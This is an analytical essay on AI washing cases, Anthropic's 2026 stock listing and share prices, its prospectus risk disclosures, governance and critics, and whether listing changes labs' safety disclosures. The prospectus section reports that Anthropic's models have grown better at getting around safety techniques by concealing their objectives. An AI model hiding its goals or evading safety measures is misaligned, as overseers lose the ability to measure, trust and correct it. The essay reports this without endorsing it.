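The SEC has punished several companies for claiming to use AI they didn't have, a practice often called "AI washing". In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a combined $400,000. Delphia had falsely claimed it used its clients' data in AI-based investment predictions, and Global Predictions had called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". In January 2025 the SEC settled, without a fine, with Presto Automation, a company formerly listed on Nasdaq that sold a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed the system removed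 the need for human order-takers, but people had to step in for the vast majority of orders.

Three months later, the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company. They alleged that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers abroad were completing them by hand.

These cases are a limited guide to how the law would treat a leading AI lab. The companies claimed to have technology that was missing or barely worked, which investigators can check by examining the product. A lab that calls its model a breakthrough is making a vaguer claim about a model that exists. The fines were also small compared with the possible gains from exaggeration. If exaggeration raises the value of a $1 billion company by even 1 percent, shareholders gain $10 million, 25 times what Delphia and Global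 Predictions paid together. Lawsuits by investors can make exaggeration much more expensive, and executives convicted of fraud can go to prison.

### Anthropic's first two weeks of trading

Anthropic (2026) announced on June 1 that it had confidentially sent the SEC draft documents for a stock-market listing. It published the documents on October 26, later offered its shares at $70 to $78, and set the final price at $83 on November 18. The sale raised $81.34 billion, the most of any listing, according to *AI stocks are selling off after Anthropic’s record IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Some of that money went to existing shareholders who sold shares.

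Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19 and closed at $97.17, up 17 percent, on a day when the S&P 500 fell 2 percent. The company's value briefly passed $2 trillion. Amazon and Alphabet, two of its biggest investors, were both down that afternoon, according to Reuters' *Wall St slides as Anthropic's debut fails to revive AI trade optimism* (2026), so their share prices would have given the wrong direction for how investors valued Anthropic.

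The next day Anthropic's shares fell 8.5 percent, and the following two weeks were just as unsettled:

| Date (2026) | Event | Closing price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 18 | Anthropic sets the offer price | $83 (offer price) |
| November 19 | First day of trading | $97.17 |
| November 20 | AI shares continue to fall | $88.91 |
| November 24 | Axios reports employees' fears about unreleased models | $81.91 |
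| November 30 | Anthropic's chief executive proposes limits on the pace of AI development | about $106 |
| December 3 | Shares reach a record | about $121 |

*Anthropic ($ANT) Share Price Falls Below $83 IPO Mark* (Faridi, 2026) is the source for the November 24 price and also gives a low of $75.61 for that day. Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) reported at 7:13 a.m. New York time, before the market opened, that the shares were already below $83. The Axios article had appeared about an hour and a half earlier. The timing is consistent with the article having lowered the share price, but AI shares had been falling for weeks.

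Anthropic's shares rose 15.86 percent on November 30, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) summarises an essay that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, published that day, which called for federal testing, audits and limits on how quickly companies can develop frontier models. The essay may have had nothing to do with the rise, since the shares had also gained 11 percent on the previous trading day. If investors did welcome the proposal, one possible reason is that limits on every lab could protect a leader from its rivals, even while slowing Anthropic itself.

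On December 3 the shares rose another 8.3 percent and closed at a record, according to 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026). ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) put the company's value at nearly $2.2 trillion during that session. The closing prices for the last two dates in the table are estimated from the reported percentage changes.

Anthropic's share price swings too much for anyone to measure yet how investors respond to its safety announcements. If its abnormal returns have a standard deviation of 8 percent a day, an announcement would have to move the shares by almost 16 percent, or about $345 billion in market value, for a one-day test to distinguish the effect from normal variation.

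### What the prospectus told investors

Anthropic's prospectus has an unusually long section on risks. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that it fills 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts its length at 69,800 words. Meta's equivalent section had 15,600 words, but Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400, so the length partly reflects how lawyers now write these documents.

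Some of the risk factors in Anthropic's S-1 are new for a stock market listing. The company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with little supervision. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes several more specific warnings. Anthropic's models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company's ability to measure how well they are aligned "may decline as a result". The models do a growing share of the company's coding and safety research, and misaligned behaviour could undermine that research. A catastrophe could also be too large for the whole insurance industry to cover.

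Anthropic often describes these dangers by their effect on its business, as one would expect in a document about risks to shareholders. For example, it says a serious incident at any leading lab could bring a public backlash and new regulation that "could adversely affect our business".

Readers disagreed about how candid the document was. Nolan calls it perhaps the wildest set of risk disclosures from any company going public. In his commentary *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic played down the danger and tried to sound as much like a normal company as possible. He notes that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, although Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent.

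The warnings are extreme by Wall Street's standards but mild compared with what the company's own leaders have said. Most are also as uninformative to investors as the general AI warnings in other companies' filings, since any leading lab could write that AI might escape human control. The statement that models are getting better at concealing their objectives is more informative, because a lab without evidence of this would have no reason to say it.

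The prospectus also describes how Anthropic lost business because of its safety position. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February, President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the defence department designated the company a supply-chain risk. A district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but an appeals panel upheld the designation in September. Anthropic told investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts decide.

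### Who controls the company

Anthropic's shareholders have little power to change what it says about safety. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people the company affects and its stated public purpose, which is to develop advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

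| Share class | Holder | Power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class A | Public investors and others | One vote per share |
| Class F | A company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters |
| Class T | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of the board |
| Class E | Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on certain limited matters |
| Class N | Mainly business partners | No vote, except where the law requires one |

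The trustees have no financial interest in the company, and Class F and Class T shares pay their holders nothing. An investor who thinks safety research is too expensive can't vote out the founders, and a hostile buyer can't take control by acquiring Class A shares. Mowshowitz reads the documents as leaving the founders in charge indefinitely, because they can overrule the trust with the employees' support. If he is right, the founders' judgement protects the company's safety policy more than the trust does.

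This structure weakens one way the share price could influence managers, but not the others. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. If it needed another $80 billion from shareholders, it would have to issue about 960 million shares at $83 each, but only about 660 million at $121. A higher price also makes employees' shares worth more, which helps the company keep its employees. For these reasons, even founders who care only about the company's mission would want a high share price.

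### The statement of November 18

On the day Anthropic set its price, a coalition published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which calls Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse it of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of using its reputation for safety to attract investors, employees and the public. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, organised the statement and announced it in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

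The signatories include the Nobel-winning economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Constantin (2026) points out in *'Not a safe AI company'* that some of them want AI development to stop and others want it to go as fast as possible. A few run technology companies, so their motives may be partly commercial, but that is hardly true of the professors.

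Constantin reports that the organisers accuse Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, lobbying to weaken AI safety bills and, in February 2026, dropping promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development on its own if necessary. The prospectus partly supports the first charge. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's core plan is to have AI build better AI, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

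Anthropic argues that a company can build AI carefully and succeed commercially, and that doing so pushes its competitors to compete on safety too. A spokesperson quoted in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) called this a "race to the top on safety" and said the company remained true to its vision. This answers the critics only if Anthropic's example improves its rivals' behaviour by more than its presence speeds up the race, and we can't determine that from share prices.

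If commercial success is part of how Anthropic makes AI safer, as the company argues, its managers can sincerely believe that protecting the share price serves the public. They could then leave out an awkward finding without feeling selfish. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar point when he warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good".

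Investors paid more than the original price range despite the statement. But Anthropic's shares weren't trading yet, so there is no earlier market price to measure a reaction against. A buyer could also have agreed with every charge in the statement and still expected the company to make money.

### From incentive to proof

No study has shown an AI lab changing what it discloses because of its share price. As of early December 2026, OpenAI had no listed shares and Anthropic had been trading for only two weeks. Alphabet and Meta have been listed for much longer, but their advertising businesses make it hard to see how any one AI disclosure affects their prices.

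Research on other companies makes it plausible that share prices shape what AI companies announce. Aboody and Kasznik (2000), in *CEO Stock Option Awards and the Timing of Corporate Voluntary Disclosures*, studied 572 firms that gave their chief executives stock options on a fixed schedule. A chief executive gains if the share price is low on the day of the award and rises later. Share prices and analysts' forecasts moved in ways consistent with executives rushing out bad news before the award and delaying good news until afterwards. Kothari, Shu and Wysocki (2009), in *Do Managers Withhold Bad News?*, found that share prices react more strongly to managers' bad news than to their good news. They concluded that managers tend to release good news early and hold back bad news until a lot has accumulated.

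These findings show that managers sometimes time announcements with the share price in mind. They don't show that AI labs do the same, because they concern dividends and earnings rather than safety tests, and most of the firms had ordinary shareholders who could replace the managers.

The events at Anthropic don't prove that share prices shape what AI companies announce, either. The company weakened its scaling policy in February, nine months before it had a listed share price. Competition with other labs or the need to raise private money could explain that decision equally well. The cautious tone that Mowshowitz noticed in the prospectus may show that Anthropic was writing for investors, but lawyers would have insisted on careful wording anyway. Nolan's sources told her that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 employees, but this can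 happen to a private company too.

A better test would be to compare the safety reports Anthropic published with its models before and after the listing. Researchers could count the failed tests, unexplained gaps and specific warnings in each report, and do the same for a lab that stayed private over the same period. If only Anthropic's reports became less specific, that would be evidence that listing had an effect. The evidence would be weak at first, since only one lab had listed and its models would have changed as well. A sharper test would be to check whether reports become vaguer shortly before the company sells new shares.

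### More scrutiny after a listing

Going public could also make a lab more honest. Investors who bought shares in Anthropic's offering can sue the company over a material false statement or omission in the prospectus without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company must now also file regular reports with the SEC, and its executives must certify them.

Legal risk appears to lead companies to disclose some bad news. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad News*, found that companies gave investors early warning of about 25 percent of large negative earnings surprises, compared with less than 10 percent of other earnings news. One likely reason is that an early warning makes it harder for shareholders to claim later that managers hid the problem. The threat of a lawsuit also adds to the cost of silence for a lab with a serious test failure. In the earlier example, silence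 was worth $15 billion to the lab with the worst result, so an expected penalty above that amount would make it publish.

Listed companies also attract people who profit from finding bad news. On the day Anthropic listed, AMD's shares fell 9.2 percent after the investigative outlet Hunterbrook said its affiliated fund was betting against the chipmaker. Investors can't easily make such a bet against a private lab. An investigator who found evidence that Anthropic had hidden a serious failure could now profit from publishing it, which gives the company a reason to publish first. Investigators could also exaggerate, since they gain when the price falls even if their report is unfair.

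The law can also make companies say less. The rule under which Anthropic announced its draft filing in June lets a company disclose only a few basic facts about a planned offering. After a listing, shareholders can use a researcher's frank remark about a model's weaknesses as evidence in a lawsuit, so lawyers may want to review statements that the researcher would once have posted online without review.

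On balance, a stock market listing should make it riskier for a lab to lie, or to hide a failure that would cost shareholders a lot of money. It does much less about harms to other people, because shareholder lawsuits and short selling both depend on investors losing money.
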